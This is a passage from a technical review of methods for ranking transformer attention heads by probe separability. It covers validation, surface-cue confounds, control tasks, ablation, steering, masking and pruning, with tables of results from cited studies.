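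*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) ranks heads in image encoders using a separately trained dictionary of features. It tests a different source of variation by retraining that dictionary on the same data. For one encoder, the rankings from three seeds had correlations of at least 0.989. For another, the Jaccard index between two runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. Intervening on the selected heads had no effect in that encoder, which the paper takes as a sign that the encoder has no localised circuit.

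A ranking that is reliable for one trained model may not apply to another copy of the same design trained from a different seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared such copies and found that heads in the middle layers were the least stable, while the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. Even if a ranking by separability is stable, a ranking by ablation may not be as stable.

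### Does the choice work on another dataset?

Gulati and Wunder also trained their probes on one mathematics dataset and tested them on the other. AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270 compared with a probe trained on the target dataset.

| Model and test dataset | Verdict | Probe | Probe, surface features removed | Surface features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 → 0.808 | 0.844 → 0.802 | 0.756 → 0.738 |
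| Gemma 3, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 → 0.808 | 0.902 → 0.567 | 0.801 → 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 → 0.819 | 0.830 → 0.774 | 0.735 → 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 → 0.763 | 0.873 → 0.624 | 0.802 → 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 → 0.757 | 0.785 → 0.723 | 0.717 → 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 → 0.595 | 0.853 → 0.448 | 0.780 → 0.771 |

*AUROC. The arrow leads from a classifier trained on the same dataset to one trained on the other.*

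The transferred probe did worse than the model's own verdict in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where the verdict was poor.

The subject matter may not be the only cause. For GSM8K, the models ran with 16-bit weights and could write up to 2,048 tokens. For MATH, they ran with 8-bit weights and could write up to 4,096. Numerical precision, token limit and dataset all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The share of wrong answers also changed, rising from 18% to 49% for Llama.

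The experiment transferred both the list of heads and the classifier trained on them, so it also can't show whether the ranking failed. The list may have contained the right heads even if the direction that separated the classes changed. To find out, one could keep the 32 heads, train a new classifier on the target data and compare it with one that uses newly chosen heads. In such a comparison by de Senneville and colleagues, reusing the heads worked almost as well as choosing new ones, but Mitra and colleagues' heads transferred poorly to a different kind of task.

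Huang and colleagues' classifier transferred much better. They trained it on one of six question-answering datasets and tested it on the others, and its average AUROC was above 0.99. With only 100 training examples, the average was still above 0.96. A classifier that used only the ten heads with the largest coefficients did better on the other datasets than one that used every head, probably because it had fewer irrelevant features to fit.

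The six datasets are fairly similar, since in each one the model has to find an answer in a passage and the positive examples are the tokens of that answer. An attention ratio also means the same thing in every dataset, while a probe on a head's output has to learn a direction that may change from one dataset to another. The result is encouraging for choosing a small set of heads, but it doesn't show that separability rankings transfer equally well.

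Even in this study, the low-ranked heads were useful when combined. Only about 5% to 10% of heads were over 80% accurate on their own, though in Mistral-7B most heads did well. When Huang and colleagues combined the 500 individually weakest heads, accuracy reached about 90%.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports results closer to Gulati and Wunder's. It averages an untrained signal over attention heads to predict whether an answer is correct. Across five models and five datasets, this signal reached an AUROC of 0.736, while a trained probe on hidden states reached 0.739 after transfer to a new domain. Training a probe on the signal improved prediction within a domain but did not help when the domain changed.

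### Length, format and other surface cues

A fresh test set from the same source doesn't protect against shortcuts. If wrong answers are longer in the training data, they will probably be longer in the test data too, and heads that track length will keep their high ranks.

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the surface cues alone. In *HalluTracer*, statement length by itself gave an AUROC of at most 0.555 on three benchmarks, at least 25 points below the paper's method, so length can't explain much of that method's result. Gulati and Wunder used seven features: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, the presence of an answer marker, and the size of the final number. These features reached 0.717 to 0.802 within a dataset. For Llama 3.1, they predicted errors better than the model's own verdict did.

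Gulati and Wunder also tried to remove these cues from the head outputs. With the surface features in a matrix $X$ and the outputs of the selected heads in $F$, they fitted a linear map $\hat B$ on the training data and kept only what it couldn't predict:

$$R=F-X\hat B.$$

Within a dataset, a probe trained on $R$ scored only 0.012 to 0.035 AUROC lower than the original probe, so most of the original probe's success didn't depend on a linear effect of these seven features. Non-linear effects and other cues could still contribute.

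This correction made transfer to MATH much worse, with Llama's AUROC falling to 0.448, below chance. One likely reason is that head outputs relate to length and format differently in the two datasets. If $B_S$ describes that relation in the training dataset and $B_T$ in the new one, subtracting $XB_S$ leaves an error of $X(B_T-B_S)$ in every corrected vector. Surface features alone transferred best, losing at most 0.030, but they were not always more accurate than the probe.

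To correct the ranking, the cues have to be removed before the heads are scored, or the classes have to be matched for length and format from the start. Removing cues from heads that have already been chosen doesn't change how they were ranked.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a different use of random labels while studying probes that identify parts of speech. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary has the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

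In a control task, each word has the same random label in the training and test sets, so the labels in the two sets are still connected. An ordinary shuffle removes any such connection, so a probe should do no better than chance on the test set.

On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe's higher selectivity is a good reason to rank heads with linear probes.

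Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The order of attention heads could change in the same way if some heads preserve the identity of individual words better than others.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give each word only one label, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so low selectivity may mean only that a head makes words easy to recognise.

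For a truthfulness dataset with several answers per question, one could give each question a random label, train the probe on some of the answers, and test it on other answers to the same questions. A high score would show that the probe can recognise the questions from a head's activations, so putting answers to the same question in both the training and test sets could inflate that head's rank. If every text appears only once and shares nothing with the others, memorising the training texts won't help the probe on the test set, and a random split is enough.

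Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property being probed. But random labels also break any link between the label and answer length, so a head that tracks length could have high selectivity for truthfulness whenever false answers are longer.

A shuffle that preserves the link can separate the two. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem because success rates varied with the position of the probed vectors. It shuffled the real labels only among vectors at the same position, so a control probe could still use position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels only among answers of similar length could control for length in the same way.

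The spread across shuffles matters as well as the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses one control with random labels and another with random directions, and divides by the spread of each. A five-point lead over the control is far more convincing if the control varies by one point than by four.

### A checklist for published rankings

1. Did the examples behind the reported score play any part in choosing the heads, their number or the probe's settings? If so, the score is probably too high.
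2. Did the researchers keep answers to the same question, or problems from the same template, on one side of the split?
3. How large is the smaller class in the test set, and how many heads competed? With about 1,000 heads, a best score within 3.25 standard errors of chance could easily be luck.
4. Did the shuffled-label runs repeat the choice of heads?
5. How many of the top heads reappear when the ranking comes from different examples, and how many would by chance? Repeating a deterministic fit with new seeds doesn't answer this.
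6. How well do random heads from the same layers do?
7. What score do length and format achieve alone, and does the ranking change after matching the classes for them?
8. Did the transfer test reuse the heads, the trained classifier or both, and did the model's precision or reply length change at the same time?
9. Did the baseline have access to as many labels as the probe?

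## Testing whether the model relies on the heads that score highest

The model may not rely on the highest-scoring heads, even if the ranking passes every test on held-out data. To check whether it does, a researcher has to change those heads' outputs and see whether the model's answers change.

### How readable and needed come apart

A head's output often encodes a label that was already in the residual stream. Suppose the label contributes 10 units along some direction of the residual stream, and a head copies the label and adds another 0.2 units along that direction. Removing the head lowers the total by only about 2%. A probe may still predict the label perfectly from the head's output, because it uses only that output and can rescale it.

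*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen3-8B. Its probes distinguished prompts that asked the model to end its reply with a set sentence from the same prompts without that instruction. The probes on 650 of the model's 1,152 heads did this perfectly, though on only 40 validation examples. Most of these heads were probably just passing on the words of the prompt. With so many heads tied for first, the ranking was almost meaningless, and steering the heads it selected produced the required ending 0.0% of the time.

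Later layers may also not use the direction that separates the classes. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, one for the label (1 or −1) and one describing the topic. A later component that applies the weights $(0, 3)$ to them gets three times the topic number, whatever the label is. If every later component gives the label zero weight, the model's answers can't depend on this head's copy of it. Ablating the head may still make the answers worse because it also removes the topic number, so a harmful ablation doesn't prove that the model was using the label.

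Backup heads cause a different problem. If two heads both carry the name of the person in a question and one copy is enough for the model to answer, ablating either head alone doesn't affect the answer, but ablating both ruins it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that such pairs look unimportant when researchers test heads one at a time.

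In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found signs of this redundancy in Llama 3 models. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, then trained all the gates together to keep the model's predictions good while a small penalty pushed the gates towards zero. If a head's gate stayed open, that particular solution needed the head. Over ten runs on syntax tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were needed in at least one run, but only 1.4% in all ten. There was less redundancy on mathematics, where 25.3% of heads were needed in every run.

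Information about a label can also be spread over far more than two heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* used non-linear probes and found that the best 48 of 960 heads held 15.8% of the total signal about correctness, and that 526 heads were needed to reach 80%. Removing the top few heads from such a model would leave most of the signal in place.

Finally, the model may need a head whose probe does no better than chance. For example, a head whose output depends only on a token's position produces the same outputs for positive and negative film reviews of equal length, so its sentiment probe scores 50%. But later heads might use the position to find the word just before "good", and without that information the model could confuse "good" with "not good".

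### How to run an ablation check

1. Divide the prompts into a discovery set, for choosing heads, and a test set.
2. Ablate a head by replacing its slice of the output projection's input. Confirm that the other slices haven't changed.
3. Measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.
4. On the test set, compare the chosen heads with random heads and with random heads from the same layers.
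5. Repeat the measurement on an unrelated task, to see whether the damage is specific.

For questions $q_i$ with right answers $a_i$, the effect of ablating head $h$ is

$$E_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(a_i\mid q_i)-\log p_{-h}(a_i\mid q_i)\Big],$$

where $p_{-h}$ is the probability that the model gives with the head ablated. Accuracy is a blunter measure. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it still comes first and accuracy doesn't move, but the log-probability falls by 0.41.

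Step 2 can replace the head's output with zeros or with its average $\bar z$. The average suits this question better because it removes only what varies from text to text, which is where the label information is. Zeros also remove the constant part of the output, which the rest of the model may depend on, and they give later layers an input unlike any in training.

A narrower test removes only the difference between the classes:

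$$z' = z-\big(\hat m\cdot(z-\bar z)\big)\,\hat m,\qquad \hat m=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}.$$

The two class means now coincide, so if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no probe can tell them apart. The rest of the head's output is unchanged. If ablating the whole head hurts performance and this edit doesn't, the model probably relies on the head for something other than the label, although a backup copy of the label elsewhere in the model would give the same result.

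Matching by layer is important because both separability and ablation effects change with depth, so a ranking that merely picked the right layers would beat heads drawn at random from all layers. In an example from *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the chosen set has two heads from layer 10 and one each from layers 15 and 19, and so does every control set. *ObserverBench* (2026) matches more strictly by taking each control head from the group that shares key and value weights with the chosen head.

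*ObserverBench* also saves compute by ablating only a shortlist of heads. It ranks 784 heads by their attention patterns, ablates the top 32 one at a time, and confirms a final set of eight on 256 separate prompts. A separability ranking could supply a shortlist in the same way, but it would leave out the positional head from the film reviews.

A group of heads can pass an ablation test even if some of them have little effect individually. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) picked six heads of a small language model without using ablation, then ablated all six together. Accuracy at continuing repeated text fell by 15.3 points, about four times as much as when matched random heads were ablated. For three of the six, ablating the head alone lowered accuracy by at most one point.

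### Ablating every head of GPT-2 small

Huang ran this kind of check on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In the main task, the prompt is four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model has to continue with the fourth. It is right 99.5% of the time, so its confidence can drop a good deal without accuracy falling. The unrelated task was simple addition. GPT-2 small gets 0.0% of the sums right, so its accuracy can't fall, but log-probability can.

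Ablating heads after the output projection instead of at its input gave a completely different top five. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057 over all 144 heads, so we would learn nothing about the heads by comparing a separability ranking with the effects measured after the projection.

The correct ranking was very stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between its order on 100 discovery examples and its order on 100 new ones. However, all the examples followed one template, and Huang tried only one split.

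| Heads ablated | Average effect on new examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Top five from the discovery set | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

*Fall in log-probability per ablated head. The range is a 95% confidence interval for the top five and the middle 90% of 1,000 draws for the others.*

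A fall of 0.412 multiplies the right word's probability by about 0.66. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind came close.

It is much less clear that these heads matter for copying in particular. Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying and got 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets of heads gave a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or beat it. The damage was specific to copying in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. In GPT-2 small, the five heads may simply matter for most tasks.

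Four of these heads are in the first two layers. Hu and colleagues' probes for correct answers performed near chance in early layers, though in other models and on a different task. If that result is typical, ranking heads by separability for an abstract label would put heads like these near the bottom.

### Finding needed heads with fewer evaluations

Huang's main experiment took just over three minutes on one desktop-class processor, but larger models have more heads and take longer per evaluation. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, cut the number of evaluations by ablating many heads at once. Each evaluation switches off a different random set. In the matrix $\Phi$, each row is one evaluation, with a 1 for every ablated head, and $y$ holds the model's accuracy each time. A sparse regression then estimates the effect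 $x_h$ of each head:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,x}\;\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y-\beta_0-\Phi x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1 .$$

Here $M$ is the number of evaluations and $\beta_0$ estimates the accuracy with no head ablated. The penalty sets most effects to zero, which is reasonable if a task depends on only a few heads. The heads with the most negative values of $x$ are the ones the task needs. Bair and colleagues also ablate each head in about the same number of evaluations, which makes the estimates more stable.

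The method did about as well as greedy search with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. Greedy search for five heads in a model with 1,024 heads takes 5,120 evaluations, so a fiftieth would be about 100. Across Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, switching off as few as five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. These heads were necessary but not sufficient, since models that kept them and lost most of the others did poorly.

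The regression assumes that the effects of ablating heads add up, which is false for backup heads. Suppose two heads back each other up, so that accuracy falls by $D$ only when both are off, and each evaluation switches off a given head with probability $q$. Ignoring the penalty, the regression then estimates each head's effect as $-qD$. This is better than one-at-a-time ablation, which would give zero. But if each evaluation ablates 4% of the heads, the estimated drop for each head is only 4% of $D$.

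If a hundred evaluations are enough to find the heads a task needs most, separability rankings lose much of their advantage in compute.

### From needed heads to readable ones

Quirke also chose heads by ablation, and only then trained probes on them. The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of computation (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times), with factual questions as a control. Quirke scored each head by how much damage ablating it did on one kind of prompt, minus the largest damage on any other kind, and kept the top five. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, the damage from ablating the chosen heads was cleanly selective.

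A nearest-mean probe on the joined contributions of each set of five needed heads identified the kind of prompt with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, while guessing would be right at most a fifth of the time. The exact operation could also be identified from single heads, including one in Llama that gave an accuracy of 0.92 for digit questions.

But Quirke's study tests whether needed heads are readable, whereas users of a separability ranking want to know whether readable heads are needed. Most needed heads can be readable even when few readable heads are needed. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and needs 20 of them for a task. If 18 of the 20 are readable, and so are 600 of the other 1,004, then 90% of needed heads are readable, but only 18 of 618 readable heads, or 3%, are needed. Quirke's probes cover the heads that ablation had selected, so the results don't show how readable the rest are.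 Probes on many of the other heads could probably separate questions about dates from questions about arithmetic, since the wording differs.

Quirke then asked whether a head's output carries a computation that would still work in a different prompt. The clock-time prompts in Qwen looked promising. Ablating the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of prompt. For the leading head, restoring the original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. The head therefore had most of its effect before the model began to answer, as expected if it carried information to later layers about which operation to perform.

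Inserting this head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into a matching prompt that asked for subtraction raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so there was no change of operation to transfer. The head had carried over general context from the first prompt, not the instruction to add.

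None of the other transfers that Quirke lists for heads active during the prompt worked either. Some had almost no effect, and in others the controls moved just as much. Similarly, a direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly separated $+$ from $-$ in problems such as $(a\pm b)\times c$, but adding it never switched the model to the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

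The study has several limits, most of which Quirke points out. The full transfer test covers roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The study uses only 25 prompts of each kind, on fixed templates, and many transfer results lack confidence intervals. The method may also be too weak to detect some real effects. Inserting a known task direction raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but it couldn't override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, an override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack portable computations.

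Transfer is also a stricter test than ranking heads requires. The Qwen head failed it, but the model's answers about clock times still got much worse without that head's group.

### Removing heads and probing the last layer

Chowdhary and colleagues combine ablation and probing in a different way. They switch heads off in Gemma-9B and then compute their score on the final layer's vector, so it measures what the rest of the model can do without those heads. The positional head from the film reviews could matter a lot by this measure, because the model might never build a separable vector without it. A head with a perfectly separable output might not matter at all if other heads supply the same information.

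They began by removing the quarter of the layers whose loss did most harm.

| Task | All heads | Most sensitive quarter of layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the equation correct? | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Is the word problem's answer correct? | 0.77 | 0.56 |

*Separability of the final-layer vector.*

The algorithm then searches those layers for a small set of heads, any ten of which restore a quarter of the lost separability, a threshold chosen by Chowdhary and colleagues. For equations, ten heads therefore count as sufficient if they raise separability from 0.55 to 0.66, still far below the original 0.99. The selected heads also varied somewhat over 20 trials, perhaps because different sets can have the same effect.

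The score, as the paper defines it, uses the same examples to find the principal components, fit the classifier and measure its accuracy. This inflates the result, but probably not by much, because the classifier has at most five inputs. With 50 independent examples per class and no signal, it would reach roughly 60% on its training data. The scores after ablation are even lower, possibly because the examples come in nearly identical pairs, which leaves less chance variation to fit. More importantly, a fall in separability doesn't show how much worse the model's own answers become.

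### Steering the heads with the best probes

The best-known evidence in favour of separability rankings comes from steering. After ranking the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B by their truthfulness probes, Li and colleagues changed the outputs of the top heads while the model wrote:

$$z \leftarrow z+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the unit vector from the false answers' mean to the true answers' mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose 48 heads. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

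In the original LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering every head reached only 35.4% at its best strength, and steering in a random direction reached 31.2%. So the direction mattered, and steering fewer heads helped. But the comparison doesn't include steering 48 random heads, so it can't show that the probes picked the right ones.

Steering also tests how the model responds to a change in a head's output, which is different from whether it relies on that head. With $\alpha$ at 15 or 20, steering moves the output by 15 to 20 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. This might make the model more truthful even if the head plays no part in truthfulness on ordinary text. If steering fails, the model may still use the head's normal output but respond badly to an extreme one.

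Later attempts to steer heads with good probes have often failed. *COMPASS* tried Li and colleagues' method on mathematics problems, choosing heads whose probes best predicted whether the model would answer correctly. It compared the results with its own ranking, which estimates how each head affects the first word of the answer:

$$s_h=\big(W_U^\top(p_+-p_-)\big)\cdot\big(W_O^h\,\sigma_h\theta_h\big).$$

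The vectors $p_+$ and $p_-$ hold the frequencies of each first token in right and wrong answers, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The score is high if pushing the head along $\theta_h$ directly favours tokens that tend to begin right answers. If pushing the head has no such effect, it scores zero even if its probe is perfect.

| Model and benchmark | No steering | Heads with the best probes | Heads with the largest estimated effect |
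|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

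*Accuracy in per cent.*

Steering the heads with the best probes lowered accuracy in eight of the nine cases. The choice of heads may not explain the whole gap between the two methods, because *COMPASS* describes the earlier one as steering along the probe's direction, not between the class means. The gains in the last column come from making the model work the problem out in a few lines. The prompts asked for an answer without any working, but right answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steering favours such openings.

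A better-controlled test kept the layers, strength, type of direction and number of heads fixed. Steering the eight heads with the largest estimated effects gave a score of 45.0% on MATH-500, compared with 41.1% for eight random heads from the same layers and 40.8% without steering. The choice of heads therefore mattered, but the test didn't include the heads with the best probes, so it doesn't show whether separability identifies effective heads any better than chance.

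*ChainSearch* comes closer to that comparison, using a model with only three million parameters trained on an arithmetic game. Probes for whether the model would succeed reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of its reasoning. Steering the heads with the greatest separation between class means did not reliably improve the answers, and neither did steering random heads. In the main comparison of steering methods, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the best settings made three or four correct answers wrong. Directions trained to make correct answers more likely didn't reliably improve the answers either, so poor head selection can't be the only reason steering failed.

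*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeated the procedure on a task about social norms. The best head in its Llama model had a validation accuracy of 78.5%, but steering the selected heads produced no gain, even after a search over the number of heads and the steering strength.

### Masking the best heads

Masking experiments test reliance more directly, and their results are more favourable. Ma and colleagues multiplied the outputs of selected heads by a factor close to zero, such as 0.001, and counted how many of the model's answers stayed close to the originals. In Llama 3.1 8B, 8.2% of retrieval answers stayed close after they masked the heads they had linked to retrieval, compared with 84.7% after they masked as many random heads. Masking the selected heads also did more damage in most of their other comparisons. An exception was mathematics in Llama 3.2 3B, where 80.1%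 of answers stayed close after masking the selected heads, compared with 69.7% after masking random ones.

The damage was not always specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the retrieval heads hurt knowledge recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did (33.3% against 38.4% unaffected). In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, only masking the recall heads hurt recall more than masking random heads did. Ma and colleagues don't rank heads by their individual separability, so these results support such a ranking only indirectly.

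Jiang and colleagues, who trained a probe on each head, offer the closest support. In their vision-language models, masking the heads they identified for a function caused a substantial decline, while masking an equal number of random heads caused only a minor one. Masking heads for an unrelated function also did less damage than masking the relevant ones. But these probes also received layer averages, so the ranking may have worked partly because it picked out the right layers. Masking the same number of random heads in each of those layers would settle whether it did.

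Comparing a selected group with random heads also leaves most of the ranking untested. Testing the whole ranking requires measuring every head's separability and ablation effect on the same task, then correlating the two. No published study appears to have done this. As with comparisons between two separability rankings, the correlation should be computed within each layer.

Noise would limit the correlation such a test could find. If two independent runs of the separability scores correlate at $r_1$ and two runs of the ablation effects correlate at $r_2$, the highest correlation we can expect between the two measures is about $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. In the earlier example with 200 test examples, $r_1$ was 0.43. Taking Huang's 0.974 for $r_2$ gives a ceiling of 0.65, even if the true scores agree perfectly. With 2,000 test examples, $r_1$ was 0.88 and the ceiling rises to 0.93. A low correlation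 on a small dataset would therefore be weak evidence against the ranking.

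## How attention heads are pruned and how much size that saves

Ablation switches a head off but leaves its weights in memory. Pruning removes the weights for good, usually in five steps.

1. Give every head a score, in most methods by running the model on some sample texts.
2. Choose the lowest-scoring heads. Some methods take them all at once. Others take a few, score the remaining heads again and repeat.
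3. Delete each chosen head's slices of the weight matrices: its rows of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ and its columns of $W_O$.
4. Retrain the remaining weights for a short time, or skip this step.
5. Measure accuracy, size and speed on texts that played no part in steps 1 to 4.

Many papers mask the chosen heads instead of deleting them, multiplying their outputs by zero, and report how accuracy changes. This is a fair test of accuracy because masking a head has the same effect on the model's output as deleting it. Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, compared the two on a small model and found differences below one part in a million. But a masked model takes up as much memory as the original and does as many multiplications.

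Deleting attention heads can speed up a model more than setting their weights to zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted half of BERT's heads, and the model processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64. In batches of one or four, the gain was under 3%. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, only set the heads' weights to zero. With half the heads zeroed, their models ranged from slightly slower to 3.5% faster, because standard attention code multiplies zeros like any other numbers.

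Deleting a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero. To replace the output with its average instead, one can add the vector $W_O^h\bar z$ to the layer's update. The vectors for all the deleted heads in a layer sum to a single vector, which takes almost no memory to store.

### How many weights a head holds

In BERT-base, each of a head's four slices has 768 × 64 weights, and the query, key and value slices come with 64 offsets each:

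$$4\times768\times64+3\times64=196{,}800.$$

All 144 heads hold 28.3 million of the model's 110 million weights, so deleting half of them saves about 13%.

Attention accounts for a smaller share of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The attention matrices hold 1.34 billion of the model's 8.03 billion weights, so deleting every head would shrink it by only 17%. The multilayer perceptrons hold 5.64 billion, and the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors hold the other 1.05 billion.

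Grouped-query attention reduces the savings further. In each layer, every group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. A query head's slices of $W_Q$ and $W_O$ have $2\times4096\times128$ weights, or 1.05 million. The group's key and value slices have another 1.05 million, but they can be removed only when all four query heads are gone. The savings from deleting half the query heads therefore depend on which ones are deleted.

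| 512 query heads deleted from Llama 3.1 8B | Weights saved | Share of model | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from every group | 0.54 billion | 6.7% | Unchanged |
| Chosen at random | 0.55 billion | 6.9% | About 6% smaller |
| 128 complete groups | 0.67 billion | 8.4% | Half the size |

Random pruning removes all four heads of a group with a probability of about 1/16, so only about 16 of the 256 groups disappear. Standard attention code also requires the same number of query heads in every group, so uneven pruning needs custom code.

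The last column can matter more than the others. A model that writes text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step, as *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) explains. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by reducing the number of key-value heads, as *Beyond Token Eviction* (2026) points out. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 16.8 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights. Deleting half the groups would save 8.4 gigabytes of cache and 1.3 gigabytes of weights. The cache saving is larger for any text longer than about 20,000 tokens.

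A ranking for such a model should therefore score whole groups. Dewage and colleagues divide a group's key-value score equally among its query heads, but they still rank and remove heads one by one, so they may remove only part of a group.

These savings are modest compared with those from other methods. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the model's size without removing any of them. Deleting 6.7% of the weights can make the model only about 7% faster at generating a single short text, because most of that time goes into reading weights from memory.

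### Gradients and learned gates

Two methods from 2019 are still the usual points of comparison. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model, and measure how sensitive the loss $\mathcal L$ is to it:

$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb E_x\left|\sum_i z_i^h\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial z_i^h}\right|.$$

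The derivative estimates how much the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0, assuming the loss changes linearly with the mask. One forward and one backward pass over the data score every head, which takes far less compute than ablating heads one by one.

Michel and colleagues used this ranking to remove 40% of the heads from a BERT model fine-tuned for natural-language inference, and 20% from an English–French translation model, without retraining and with no noticeable loss in performance. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. They also tried ranking heads by how much performance fell when each was ablated alone, which worked less well. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when ablated alone, so most of that ranking may have been noise.

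Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training a finished translation model with a charge for every gate that might be open:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq0).$$

The number of open gates has no useful gradient, so each gate is a random number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its distribution. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

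On English–Russian translation, the method removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, it removed 44 of 48 and lost 0.25. These results look much better than those of Michel and colleagues, but the encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. Voita and colleagues did see heads that had attended to neighbouring words also begin to track syntax. They froze the decoder and kept all its heads.

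### Seventy per cent of the heads in OPT-66B

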